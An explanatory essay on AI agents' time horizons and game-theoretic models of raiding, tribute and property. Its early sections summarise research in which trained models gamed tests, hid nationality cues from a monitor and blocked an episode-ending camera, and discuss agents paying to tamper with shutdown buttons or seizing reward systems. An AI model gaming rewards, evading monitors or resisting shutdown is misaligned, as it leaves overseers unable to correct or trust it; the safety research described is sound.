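Developers need not leave the horizon to chance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive to set things up for later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The myopic part sets γ to 0, so that the algorithm strengthens an action only for the reward that arrives at that step. An agent trained on immediate results alone would be poor at anything that takes several steps, so an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

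reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer must judge the action before its consequences are known, so the foresight in the agent's behaviour comes from the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under this scheme has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. A raid whose gains came only at a later step would therefore earn the agent no reward in training unless the overseer approved of it.

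The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that bad code could pass. Its measured score was higher than the MONA-trained model's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect these hints. The MONA model's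 decisions did not depend on nationality.

The third was a small grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. Agents with a long optimization horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice. The fully myopic agent scored once, as intended.

MONA's protection depends on where approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals returned. MONA also doesn't guarantee which goals the model ends up with, because it removes an incentive but not any long-term goal the model already had. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, one commenter expects ordinary training to be quite limited in time anyway, but supports MONA because long-term desires might still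 arise by accident.

A short horizon makes an agent worse at long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA will earn less reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition. They give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which top Go players first took for a blunder and an overseer would probably not have approved. Because of this lost reward, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they think are still limited.

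Without a far-sighted overseer, the loss is greater. Suppose a job requires 1 unit of effort a day for ten days and pays 20 units on the eleventh. At the start, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 values the payment at 7.0 units and the work at 6.5, so it takes the job. An agent with a factor of 0.85 values the payment at 3.9 and the work at 5.4, so it refuses. A daily factor of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of over 3,800 per cent a year. An agent can therefore be useful for jobs that last a week or two and care almost nothing about next year, so demand for agents that can finish long projects is weak evidence that they will be patient by an investor's standards.

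### Patience and the shutdown button

Safety is another argument for short horizons. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that pursues goals competently, shuts down when people press a button, and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. In the third, he shows that under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses at earlier steps to prevent or cause a button press at later ones, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

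Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day for as long as it runs, starting tomorrow, and nothing once it shuts down. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone presses it before tomorrow's work begins. Tampering with the button today would cut that chance to 10 per cent. With a daily discount factor of δ, continuing to run is worth δ/(1 − δ), so the agent will give up as much as 0.4 × δ/(1 − δ) to tamper.

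| Daily discount factor | Most the agent will pay to tamper |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 units |
| 0.9 | 3.6 units |
| 0.99 | 39.6 units |

Thornley's results hold only for agents that meet his conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the conditions for the first theorem, which links an agent's preferences about shutdown to what it does about the button. Among other things, the agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options it has, and it must plan by reasoning backwards from its later choices. A trained agent might violate one of these conditions. Thornley suggests looking for solutions there, though on a first look he found no condition whose violation would clearly be both helpful and feasible in a useful agent. Some researchers have since proposed training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Such an agent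 could be patient about everything else, so developers would not have to give up long-term planning to keep control of the button.

### Taking a time preference from the user or role

A language model may lack the stable time horizon that the arguments so far assume. It learned to write by imitating many people with different time preferences, including pension trustees, gamblers and parents saving for school fees, and developers then trained it to follow instructions. On this view, the model has no definite discount rate until someone gives it a user or a role.

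Suppose an agent must choose between $100 now and $110 in a year. If it acts for an endowment that discounts at 2 per cent a year, with continuous compounding, the $110 is worth $107.80 today and the agent waits. If it acts for a shopkeeper who needs cash and discounts at 50 per cent, the $110 is worth $66.70 and the agent takes the $100. Both agents could be copies of the same model. To learn how patient such an agent is, a trading partner would have to ask whom it works for, and the answer might change with the next assignment.

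*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives one account of how this could work, in which a model's motivations are internal features that sit between the input and the choice of each word, and that the model uses to simulate personas. Reward-seeking seems to vary with context too. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might try to please the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training, so they define reward-seeking for a particular set of inputs. Kokotajlo also allows for "if-else" compromises, in which an agent pursues different goals in different situations.

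But training may give a model a lasting persona. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own rewards while it answered questions that were mostly about itself. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same questions but produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Each was largely consistent from one question to the next. Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test time preference. Still, if training can give a model a lasting character that nobody chose, it might also give the model a lasting time preference.

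Instructions are also incomplete. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug or run a small shop rarely says how much next year matters, so the agent has to rely on a default. That default works much like a time preference of the agent's own. Measured discount rates can show how strong it is and how easily a change of role overrides it.

### What short-sighted agents would still seize

An agent with a short horizon has fewer reasons to take things, but it may still want whatever helps with its present task. Suppose the task ends in an hour, and seizing another agent's processors would add a net 4 units to its score. The victim would respond tomorrow by doing 50 units of damage. An agent that cares only about the task would seize the processors. An agent that also cares about what happens afterward would hold back unless it were extremely impatient, with a daily discount factor below 0.08. A time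 horizon that ends with the task can therefore weaken deterrence far more than steep discounting does.

The same agent would have no use for a mine that opens next week. It would take processors, passwords or access to the grader and ignore most things whose value comes from keeping them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The independent evaluator METR found in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

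Larger seizures take more time, so the length of the episode matters most for them. Redwood Research thinks an agent rewarded after one small piece of work is unlikely to have time to disempower people before the reward arrives. If the agent regards its whole deployment as a single episode, taking control becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward. Agents that each care about only one action would find taking control harder still, unless they worked together. Redwood Research is not much reassured by this, because an agent that gained control of the reward system could reward the others while giving up almost nothing.

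An agent's short horizon may also not last. Redwood Research suggests that an agent that mostly wants immediate reward but also has a weak long-term goal may come to follow that goal as it reflects on its values during deployment. The long-term goal gives the agent much more reason to shape what it will want later than the desire for immediate reward does.

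## The case that patience protects possession

A raider usually gains at once and loses later, when the victim retaliates or stops cooperating. An agent that gives more weight to later losses therefore has more reason to leave its neighbours' holdings alone. How much patience this takes depends on how much the raider can gain and how the victim can respond.

### The raid game

Suppose two agents each hold a store of goods, and in every round each decides whether to raid the other. The table shows what an agent gets in one round.

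| | The other refrains | The other raids |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent refrains** | 10 | 4 |
| **The agent raids** | 14 | 6 |

If two players meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and get 6 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had refrained.

If there is no last round, each agent can use grim trigger, the rule of refraining until the other raids and then raiding for ever. Against an opponent that follows this rule, refraining for good is worth 10/(1 − δ). A raid brings 14 now and 6 in every later round. Refraining is therefore at least as good if

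10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ, so the discount factor must be at least 0.5. A raider gains 4 now and loses 4 in each later round, and at a factor of 0.5 those later losses are together worth exactly 4 today.

This test is easy for agents that deal with each other often. A discount factor of 0.5 per round corresponds to a discount rate of 69 per cent a year if a round lasts a year, but about 3,600 per cent a year if it lasts a week. With weekly rounds, almost any agent that cares at all about the following months would pass.

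The threat is credible because raiding back against an opponent that always raids yields 6, while refraining yields 4. It is also harsher than necessary, since the agents could raid each other for a fixed number of rounds after an offence and then make peace. One round is too little to deter an agent that discounts the future at all, but two rounds are enough with a discount factor of at least 0.62, and three with at least 0.54. Three rounds of punishment therefore require only slightly more patience than permanent punishment does.

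A raider may still hope to escape punishment, because both agents would do better to make peace at once than to raid each other for even one round. The victim has no such reason to relent if the punishment compensates it. Suppose the offender must refrain from raiding for one round while the victim raids it, and then peace returns. The victim gets 14 in that round and the offender gets 4. This penalty deters raids at discount factors of two-thirds or more. An offender that patient will also accept the penalty, because by resisting it would gain 2 now but lose 6 in the next round, when the penalty would still be due.

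### What the folk theorem leaves open

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) generalised the reasoning behind grim trigger. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single-round game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) allowed harsher threats, so that an outcome need only give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them, with a further condition for three or more players. Both thresholds are 6 in the raid game, but they differ when one side is much stronger.

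Patience does not prevent raiding if both agents know which round is last and each is sure what the other wants. Both would raid in the last round, so neither would have anything to lose by raiding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Fudenberg and Maskin also show that in a long game with a known end, a small doubt about what the other player wants can restore nearly the full range of outcomes that are possible without a known end.

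The theorem shows that patient agents can respect each other's holdings, but not that they will. Constant raiding is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, because neither agent gains by refraining alone. Patience can also sustain one-sided raiding. Suppose one agent raids the other every second round, neither raids in between, and any departure from this schedule leads to permanent raiding by both. The raider averages 12 a round and the victim 7. Permanent raiding would give the victim only 6 a round, so it does better to tolerate the raids if its discount factor is at least about 0.84. This threshold is well above the 0.5 needed for mutual respect, so an increase in patience can make one-sided raiding sustainable where it was not before.

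The folk theorem says that a repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. Rasmusen (1992) notes that there are many versions of the theorem, depending on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". None of them picks out a single outcome. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Fudenberg and Maskin themselves called the theory "somewhat disappointing" in 1993 for this reason.

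### Working under the threat of a fight

The payoffs in the raid game are given, while in Muthoo's model they depend on how hard the players choose to work and how well they fight. Each player sees what both have produced before deciding whether to fight, and a fight takes place if either wants one. Each player has a fixed probability of winning, and the winner takes everything the other produced in that period. Sometimes nobody wins, and both keep what they have.

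Muthoo assumes in this model that a fight destroys nothing and that the players don't mind risk, partly because these assumptions make property harder to establish. Insecurity does harm because people work less when they may lose what they make.

Suppose a player who does L units of work produces 2√L, and its payoff is the output it keeps minus L. If its output is safe, it does 1 unit of work, produces 2 and gets a payoff of 1. If its rival would win a fight with probability p, it expects to keep only a share 1 − p of its output, so it does (1 − p)² units of work and produces 2(1 − p).

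When two players each have a 0.3 chance of winning, each produces 1.4 and ends up with 0.91. They never fight, since each would expect to lose as much as it took. But output is 30 per cent lower than under secure property, because a player that worked harder would give its rival a reason to attack. Muthoo compares this to Hobbes's view that the fear of war shapes people's lives even when there is no fighting.

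Now suppose that both players work fully and leave each other's output alone, and that after any violation they return for good to working less under the threat of a fight. The threat is credible because that outcome is an equilibrium in its own right. Muthoo's first theorem gives the lowest discount factor at which player i will respect the other's output:

critical δᵢ = 1 − Δᵢ / [pᵢ(Fⱼ − Nⱼ)].

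Here Δᵢ is what player i gains in each period from having property, pᵢ is its chance of winning, and Fⱼ and Nⱼ are the other player's output with and without property. The denominator is the extra loot a raider can expect from a victim that felt safe and worked fully. The more this exceeds the player's own gain from property, the more patient the player has to be.

For the two players above, property is worth 0.09 a period and the extra loot is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, so the critical factor is 0.5. It is the same for every pair of equal fighters with these production and cost functions. If each has a chance p of winning, a player who raids a trusting partner gains p² and then loses p² in each later period because property is gone. Being better at fighting raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the critical factor.

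### When one player is stronger

The result changes sharply if one player wins with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.1. Without property, the weak player works little and produces 1.2, while the strong one produces 1.8 and attacks every period.

| | Strong player | Weak player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without property | 1.29 | 0.54 | 1.83 |
| With property | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

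Property would increase the two players' combined wealth but make the strong player poorer. The threat of returning to ordinary fighting can't deter the strong player, because it prefers fighting to property. The formula gives the strong player a critical discount factor of 1.91. Since discount factors can't exceed 1, it would raid however patient it was. Muthoo uses cases like this to dispute the common view that life without property is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from peace.

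The weak player can make a harsher threat. If it stops working and fights every period, there is nothing to steal from it, and the best the strong player can do is earn 0.81. Muthoo's second theorem uses this worst case to find a lower bound on patience. The strong player's best raid on a trusting partner is worth 1.61, so even the threat of a permanent strike deters it only if

1 ≥ (1 − δ) × 1.61 + δ × 0.81,

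which requires a discount factor of at least 0.7625. Below that, no threat can sustain property. The theorem does not show that property is possible above it, because it takes no account of whether the weak player would carry out the threat.

The weak player would not carry out a permanent strike. A striker gets 0.18 a period, from the occasional fight it wins, and could get 0.54 by going back to work and putting up with the raids. But a temporary strike can be credible. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, and the weak player responds to a raid by striking for five periods, after which both respect property again. If it gives up early, the strong player goes back to raiding it permanently. The strong player would gain 0.61 from the raid and lose 0.70 in present value from the strike, so it doesn't raid. For the weak player, completing the strike and then having secure property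 is worth 6.6, against 5.4 for giving up, so it would carry out the strike.

This is the best case for patience in the example, because ordinary retaliation fails and only the prospect of a distant settlement makes the strike worthwhile. It requires patience on both sides, and it is fragile because both would gain by ending the strike early. A strong player that expects this has less to fear.

None of this would be necessary if the weak player were better armed. If its chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the strong player's payoff without property falls to 0.97, and ordinary retaliation deters the strong player at a discount factor of 0.91. If the chance rises to 0.4, the two players are equals and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. Muthoo warns that arming a weak player can also undermine property by making that player more willing to fight. That doesn't happen in this example because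 the weak player gains so much from property.

Greater strength can even hurt the player that has it. If the strong player's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the rival's stays at 0.1, the strong player's payoff without property falls from 1.29 to 1.13, because the rival now produces only 0.4.

In *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, Leeson argues that the folk theorem may not hold when some agents are physically stronger than others. The example is a proposed kind of private community in which one proprietor owns everything and tenants live under voluntary contracts. Leeson argues that the proprietor would maximise its profits by breaking those contracts and extorting the tenants. Muthoo's model suggests how this could happen without contradicting the theorem. Suppose the weak player has no chance of winning a fight. Its strike would then leave the strong player free to work in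 safety and earn 1, the same as it would earn by respecting property. The theorem does not apply here, because equal respect gives the strong player no more than the worst payoff its rival can impose.

### Paying the stronger player

The weak player can also pay the strong one not to raid. Muthoo lets the players agree on a regular payment and return to ordinary fighting if either breaks the agreement. In the example, the strong player loses 0.29 a period by not raiding and the weak player gains 0.46 from secure property, so very patient players could settle on any payment between the two. If they split the gain equally, the payment is 0.375, which leaves the weak player with 0.625 a period instead of 0.54 and the strong one with 1.375 instead of 1.29.

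The range narrows as the players become less patient. Under Muthoo's conditions, it closes at a discount factor of 0.5, but these conditions omit the case where a strong player takes the payment and then attacks in the same period. If such an attack also puts the payment at risk, ruling it out requires a discount factor of about 0.70.

| Discount factor | Least the strong player must receive | Most the weak player will pay |
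|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.451 | 0.454 |
| 0.8 | 0.391 | 0.456 |
| 0.9 | 0.338 | 0.458 |
| 0.99 | 0.295 | 0.460 |

Patience therefore affects how much the weak player must give up for peace, as well as whether peace is possible. At a discount factor of 0.7, the weak player must hand over nearly all it gains from security, but at 0.99 it might keep more than a third, depending on how well it bargains.

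Tribute requires less patience than the five-period strike, and the weak player never has to go without income. The threat behind it, a return to ordinary fighting, is also credible without any further arrangement. But tribute protects only what the weak player has left after the payment, and the size of the payment depends on how dangerous its neighbour is.

Wittenberg finds in *Predatory equilibria* that repeated dealings can increase what predators receive. In this model, two players divide their wealth between producing goods and claiming a share of what both produce. Each player's income becomes its wealth for the next round. If both cut their claiming efforts in proportion, each gets the same share of a larger output.

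Suppose a producer makes 8 units, a predator makes 2, and the predator's threats secure it 60 per cent of the total. The predator ends up with 6 units, 4 of them taken from the producer. If each then halves its effort on claiming, output might rise to 12 and 3. With the same share, the predator would end up with 9 units, 6 of them taken from the producer. The producer would also gain, keeping 6 units instead of 4, so patient players could keep to this arrangement for fear of returning to the old one. Anyone counting open attacks would conclude that property had become more secure, although the predator takes more than before. Wittenberg likens some of these transfers to protection money, paid because of what the predator could do rather than because of any threat it has made.

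This model limits how far the players can disarm. If one player puts all its wealth into production and the other can seize all of it, a single betrayal takes everything and ends the game, leaving nobody to punish the raid. Giving each player some wealth that nobody can seize removes this problem, because a betrayed player can recover and retaliate. A little secure property can therefore help patient agents establish more of it.

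### How people behave in repeated games

Experimenters can't make two people play forever, so they have a computer decide at random after each round whether there will be another. The probability of another round (the continuation probability) replaces the discount factor in the calculations, because a payoff that may never arrive counts for less, just as a delayed one does.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports an experiment in which 266 students each played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 points and the other player got 12. If both defected, each got 25. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the continuation probability. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game and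 the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

| Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest probability needed | Cooperation at a probability of 1/2 | Cooperation at a probability of 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Players cooperated more when they could expect more rounds, at every level of reward. But they often failed to cooperate even when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. For example, with a reward of 40 and a 50% chance of another round, four-fifths of first moves were defections.

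The 2016 survey found the same pattern in pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By their fifteenth game, 17 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of games where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 53 per cent did in games where it could. Very few people cooperated in one game where cooperation was an equilibrium but anyone who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained them.

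The grim-trigger condition assumes that the other player is willing to cooperate, but a real player has to guess. In the raid game, an agent that refrains against a determined raider gets 4 in the first round instead of 6. The condition leaves out this loss, which the agent must weigh against the gains from peace if its partner uses grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.55, refraining is worthwhile only if the agent puts the chance of such a partner at 69 per cent or more. At 0.75 a chance of 20 per cent is enough, and at 0.9 only 6 per cent.

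Once patience exceeds the threshold of 0.5, peace is already an equilibrium, but more patience still greatly reduces the trust an agent needs before it will try peace. Dal Bó and Fréchette use a calculation of this kind to compare experiments, and it predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium condition alone. People cooperated at high rates only where cooperation was worthwhile even for someone who thought their partner would probably defect.

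The continuation probability matters more once people have experience. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising it from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. In the 2011 experiment, a player whose last partner had opened by cooperating was more likely to open that way with the next one. Few players relied on grim trigger. Always defecting and tit for tat (which copies the partner's last move) accounted for about 80 per cent of what experienced players did.

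The length of a game alone doesn't explain these results. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a known last round, and people cooperated more when the end was random. These experiments varied the chance of another round, which was the same for everyone in a given treatment, and did not measure how patient the participants were. They support the claim that agents restrain themselves when later rounds matter to them, but they don't show whether patient people restrain themselves more than impatient ones.

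*Investing to cooperate* (Benoît, Galbiati and Henry, 2017) reports an investment experiment that comes closer to property. In it, 132 people played games that had an 85% chance of continuing after each round. An investor could spend 0, 1, 6 or 11 tokens at the start, and larger investments made a prize more likely in each later round. In some sessions the investor had legal protection and kept every prize. In others, the investor and a second player each chose whether to share the prize or try to grab it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything.

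Average investment was slightly higher without legal protection, partly because a larger investment makes future prizes more likely, which gives the second player more to lose by grabbing. With a prize of 8 tokens and an investment of 1, grabbing gains a player 4 tokens immediately but risks future sharing worth 6.8, so sharing can last. The researchers also ran sessions in which the prize was twice as large and half as likely. Future sharing was still worth 6.8 tokens, but the immediate gain from grabbing rose to 8. An investor could make future sharing worth more than that gain only by investing more.

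Investments of 1 did become less common in these sessions, as some investors invested nothing and others invested the maximum. After an investment of 1, second players also tended to grab more when prizes were large and rare, though this was statistically clear only after the researchers accounted for differences in attitudes to risk. A windfall therefore threatens peace more than a steady income of the same average value. Benoît and colleagues cite a study of the mining industry that found that governments were much more likely to expropriate companies during price booms.

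Even when everything went well, the unprotected investor kept only half of each prize. Like the weak player in Muthoo's model, it gave up part of its output to secure the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that people would lose nothing by doing without property law.

### Possession as a convention

Patient agents can settle into peace, constant raiding or regular tribute, so something other than patience must determine which. Possession itself may do this. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the economist Robert Sugden both studied contests in which each party follows the rule of defending what it holds and giving way when the other holds it.

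Suppose two agents want the same thing, worth 10 to each, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −16. If both fight and are evenly matched, each can expect (10 − 16)/2, or −3. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, they share it and get 5 each. Now suppose the rule is that the holder fights and the newcomer gives way. A newcomer facing a holder who follows the rule gets −3 by fighting and nothing by giving way, so it gives way. A holder who expects this gets 10 by standing firm and only 5 by offering to share. Each therefore does best to follow the rule as long as the other does.

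The opposite rule, under which holders always give way to newcomers, is equally stable in theory. But things would then change hands at every meeting, and nobody would have much reason to look after or improve what they held. Possession is also easy to see, since agents can often tell who is holding a thing without knowing who made it, who needs it most or what anyone agreed earlier. Sugden argued that people could come to follow such rules without anyone designing or enforcing them.

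The newcomer gives way because it would lose more by fighting today than the prize is worth. This doesn't require patience, since the newcomer would give way even if it expected never to meet the holder again.

In the raid game, by contrast, a lone raider gets 14 and no injury offsets the gain, so a convention can't restrain agents unless they also care about later rounds. But it can settle what counts as a raid. Suppose one agent leaves some processors idle, and another takes them in the belief that unused machines are free to all. The first agent considers this a raid and retaliates, which the second considers an unprovoked attack. Under grim trigger, this single misunderstanding would end the peace for good, however patient both agents were. A shared rule that things belong to whoever holds them prevents some of these disputes, if both agents agree on what holding means. Agreeing on this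 is harder for data, which several agents can hold at once, than for a machine in a locked room.

A convention also helps agents trust each other. An agent that has often seen its neighbours respect possession can reasonably expect its next partner to do the same, and the patient agent in the earlier calculation needed only a small chance of a peaceful partner to refrain. In large populations, this expectation depends on what agents can learn about each other's past conduct. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys this and other conditions for cooperation. However, a convention of tribute can become just as familiar, and patient agents who expect everyone to give tribute to the strong will have the same kind of reason to keep giving it.

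## The case that patience encourages seizure

In the raid game, the victim of a raid is still there in the next round and can raid back. If a raid is decisive, the victim can't retaliate, so the raider can benefit indefinitely. A patient agent gives those later benefits more weight and may attack for that reason.

### A decisive raid

Suppose two agents live at peace and each gets 10 units a period. One of them can strike first, at a single cost of 5 units. With probability 0.6 the strike succeeds, and the striker gets 18 units in that period and in every later one. If it fails, the striker gets nothing, then or ever again. Peace is worth 10/(1 − δ), and a strike is worth

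0.6 × 18/(1 − δ) − 5.

The strike brings in an average of 10.8 units a period, 0.8 more than peace. An agent therefore gains by attacking if 0.8/(1 − δ) is greater than 5, which requires a discount factor above 0.84. An agent with a factor of 0.9 attacks because it values the strike at 103 and peace at 100, while an agent with a factor of 0.5 values them at 16.6 and 20 and doesn't attack. If a period lasts a year, a factor of 0.84 corresponds to a discount rate of about 17 per cent with continuous compounding, or 19 per cent in the textbook form 1/(1 + ρ). Most human investors have lower discount rates than this, so an agent as patient as they are would attack.

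The result is sensitive to the odds.

| Chance of success | Average income per period | Strike pays at a discount factor above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9.9 | never |
| 0.57 | 10.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 10.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 12.6 | 0.48 |

Patience can make up for the initial cost of a strike, but not for a low chance of success. If that chance is below about 56 per cent, a strike brings in less per period on average than peace, so caring more about later periods doesn't help. If a successful striker had to wait one period before collecting anything, the patience threshold at a 60 per cent chance of success would rise from 0.84 to 0.95. Attitudes to risk can matter even more. An agent whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its income would refuse a 40 per cent chance of ruin in this example, however patient it was.

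The threatened agent might also keep the peace by handing over some of its units, as the weaker player did in Muthoo's model. At a discount factor of 0.95, the strike is worth the same as a steady 10.55 units a period. The other agent could hand over 0.55 a period and keep 9.45, which is much better than a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. But this works only if just one agent can strike first. If both can, each wants at least 10.55 units a period to stay at peace, and there are only 20 to divide. Above a discount factor of 0.84, no division satisfies both agents.

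### Arming for a later advantage

Patience can also lead agents to waste resources without any decisive raid. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) study two agents that divide their resources between production and arms in each of two periods. The better-armed agent gets the larger share of what they jointly produce. Each agent's resources in the second period are proportional to its payoff in the first, so a lead in arms in the first period increases both its income in that period and its resources in the second.

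In a simplified version, more patient agents spend more on arms. Suppose two agents each start with 10 units, produce with whatever they don't spend on arms, and divide their joint output in proportion to their arms. In the second period, they divide another 20 units in proportion to what they earned in the first. Each agent does best to spend 5 + 5δ on arms, where δ is the weight it gives to the second period.

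| Discount factor | Each agent's spending on arms | Joint output in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 1 |

Neither agent gets ahead, because they arm equally and split everything in half. The more they care about the second period, the more resources they put into arms that cancel each other out.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos find that waste increases with how much the agents value the future, how fast resources can grow, how large the agents' initial resources are, and how effective conflict is. The simplified version reproduces all of these effects except that of initial resources, which don't change the wasted share because doubling every quantity leaves the proportions unchanged. If there were 24 units to divide in the second period instead of 20, agents with a discount factor of 0.5 would each spend 8 on arms rather than 7.5. If there were still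 20 units but a lead in arms brought a smaller lead in income, so that shares depended on the square roots of the two arsenals, they would each spend 5 rather than 7.5.

In *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future*, Hausken (2008) argues that trade reverses some of Skaperdas and Syropoulos's findings about the discount factor. In the model, each agent produces a different good and can get the other's by raiding or exchange. When agents value the future more, they raid less in the first period relative to the second. Faster growth has the same effect, while costlier defence and more usable loot increase early raiding.

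But Hausken also changed how the two periods are connected. An agent's later resources depend on what it produced in the first period, not on what it captured. If resources grow by half between periods, an agent that spends 4 of its 10 units on raiding and guarding produces 6 and begins the second period with 9. An agent that only produces begins with 15. Early raiding therefore makes an agent poorer later, which gives a patient agent a reason to delay raiding even without trade. Hausken also tried tying later resources to the agent's overall payoff, including loot, and reports qualitatively similar results, so the link to production probably isn't the whole explanation.

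### Fighting when settlement is possible

Two well-armed agents could avoid the destruction of fighting by dividing the goods according to their chances of winning. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) used a model with a limited number of periods to show that open conflict can occur even when neither side is mistaken about the other. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) extends the argument to adversaries whose interaction has no final period.

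In their model, two groups compete for the same output in every period. They can make short-term bargains but cannot enforce a promise to disarm, so each must keep arming to maintain its bargaining position. A fight destroys part of the current period's output. The loser can never challenge the winner, who takes all the output from the next period on and no longer needs arms.

War thus costs the two sides D units of output once, while peace costs them A units of arms spending in every later period. They fight if the later arms spending is worth more today than the destruction:

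Aδ/(1 − δ) > D, or δ > D/(A + D).

Suppose output is 100, each group spends 10 a period on arms, and a fight destroys 40. The threshold discount factor is 40/60, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.8, an equal division is worth 210 to each group, not counting what it has already spent on arms this period. A fight that each has an even chance of winning is worth 230. Each group expects 30 today from fighting, compared with 50 from settling, but the chance of taking all later output, with no need to arm, outweighs that loss. No side payment can prevent this war, because a payment only moves output from one group to the other, and together they expect 460 from war and 420 from peace.

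The groups could do better than either by disarming together, which would be worth 250 to each. McBride and Skaperdas exclude this by considering only strategies that depend on the present situation, not on the groups' past behavior. They regard the agreements of the folk theorem as fragile, and they note in a later paper that a trigger strategy becomes ineffective when the loser of a fight can't punish anyone afterwards.

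If the groups can also choose how much to arm, patience encourages war in a second way, because a more valuable future is worth spending more to win. If a fight destroys half of a period's output and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms, the groups fight at any discount factor above about 0.44.

The amounts become implausible at higher discount factors. At 0.6 the two groups would together spend their entire output on arms in every period, and at 0.9 they would spend nearly five times their output. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that the groups would probably run short of money, which could prevent some wars. They add that rebel groups have sometimes raised funds by selling the rights to minerals they hoped to capture. Still, much of the case for war between very patient groups in this version depends on the cost of an arms race that neither could afford.

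McBride and Skaperdas also study a contest in which equally strong groups must get two victories ahead to win outright. Each victory improves the odds in the next battle, so a group that wins the first has a 75 per cent chance of winning the second. Peace is more likely than when a single victory is enough, because total victory takes longer to reach and is worth less at the outset. More patience still makes war more likely, because only total victory lets a group stop paying for arms.

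McBride and Skaperdas think their argument helps explain why civil wars last so long. Since 1945 these wars have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough that each side should know roughly how strong the other is. The chance of lasting dominance could still keep both sides fighting. This explanation fits the version of their model with several battles better than the basic version, in which one fight settles everything.

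### Experiments on fighting and settling

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the basic model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer paired each student with a new partner for each match in a series. The two students competed for 100 points a round, and each spent 30 points on arms. If both chose to split, each kept 20 points in every round. If either chose to fight, each had an even chance of winning. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. The students chose once per match, knowing the chance that each round would lead to another.

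The model predicts fighting if that chance is above one-third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students fought more than twice as often when the match might continue. Dal Bó had used the same continuation probabilities in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where a greater chance of further rounds made people cooperate more. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the game.

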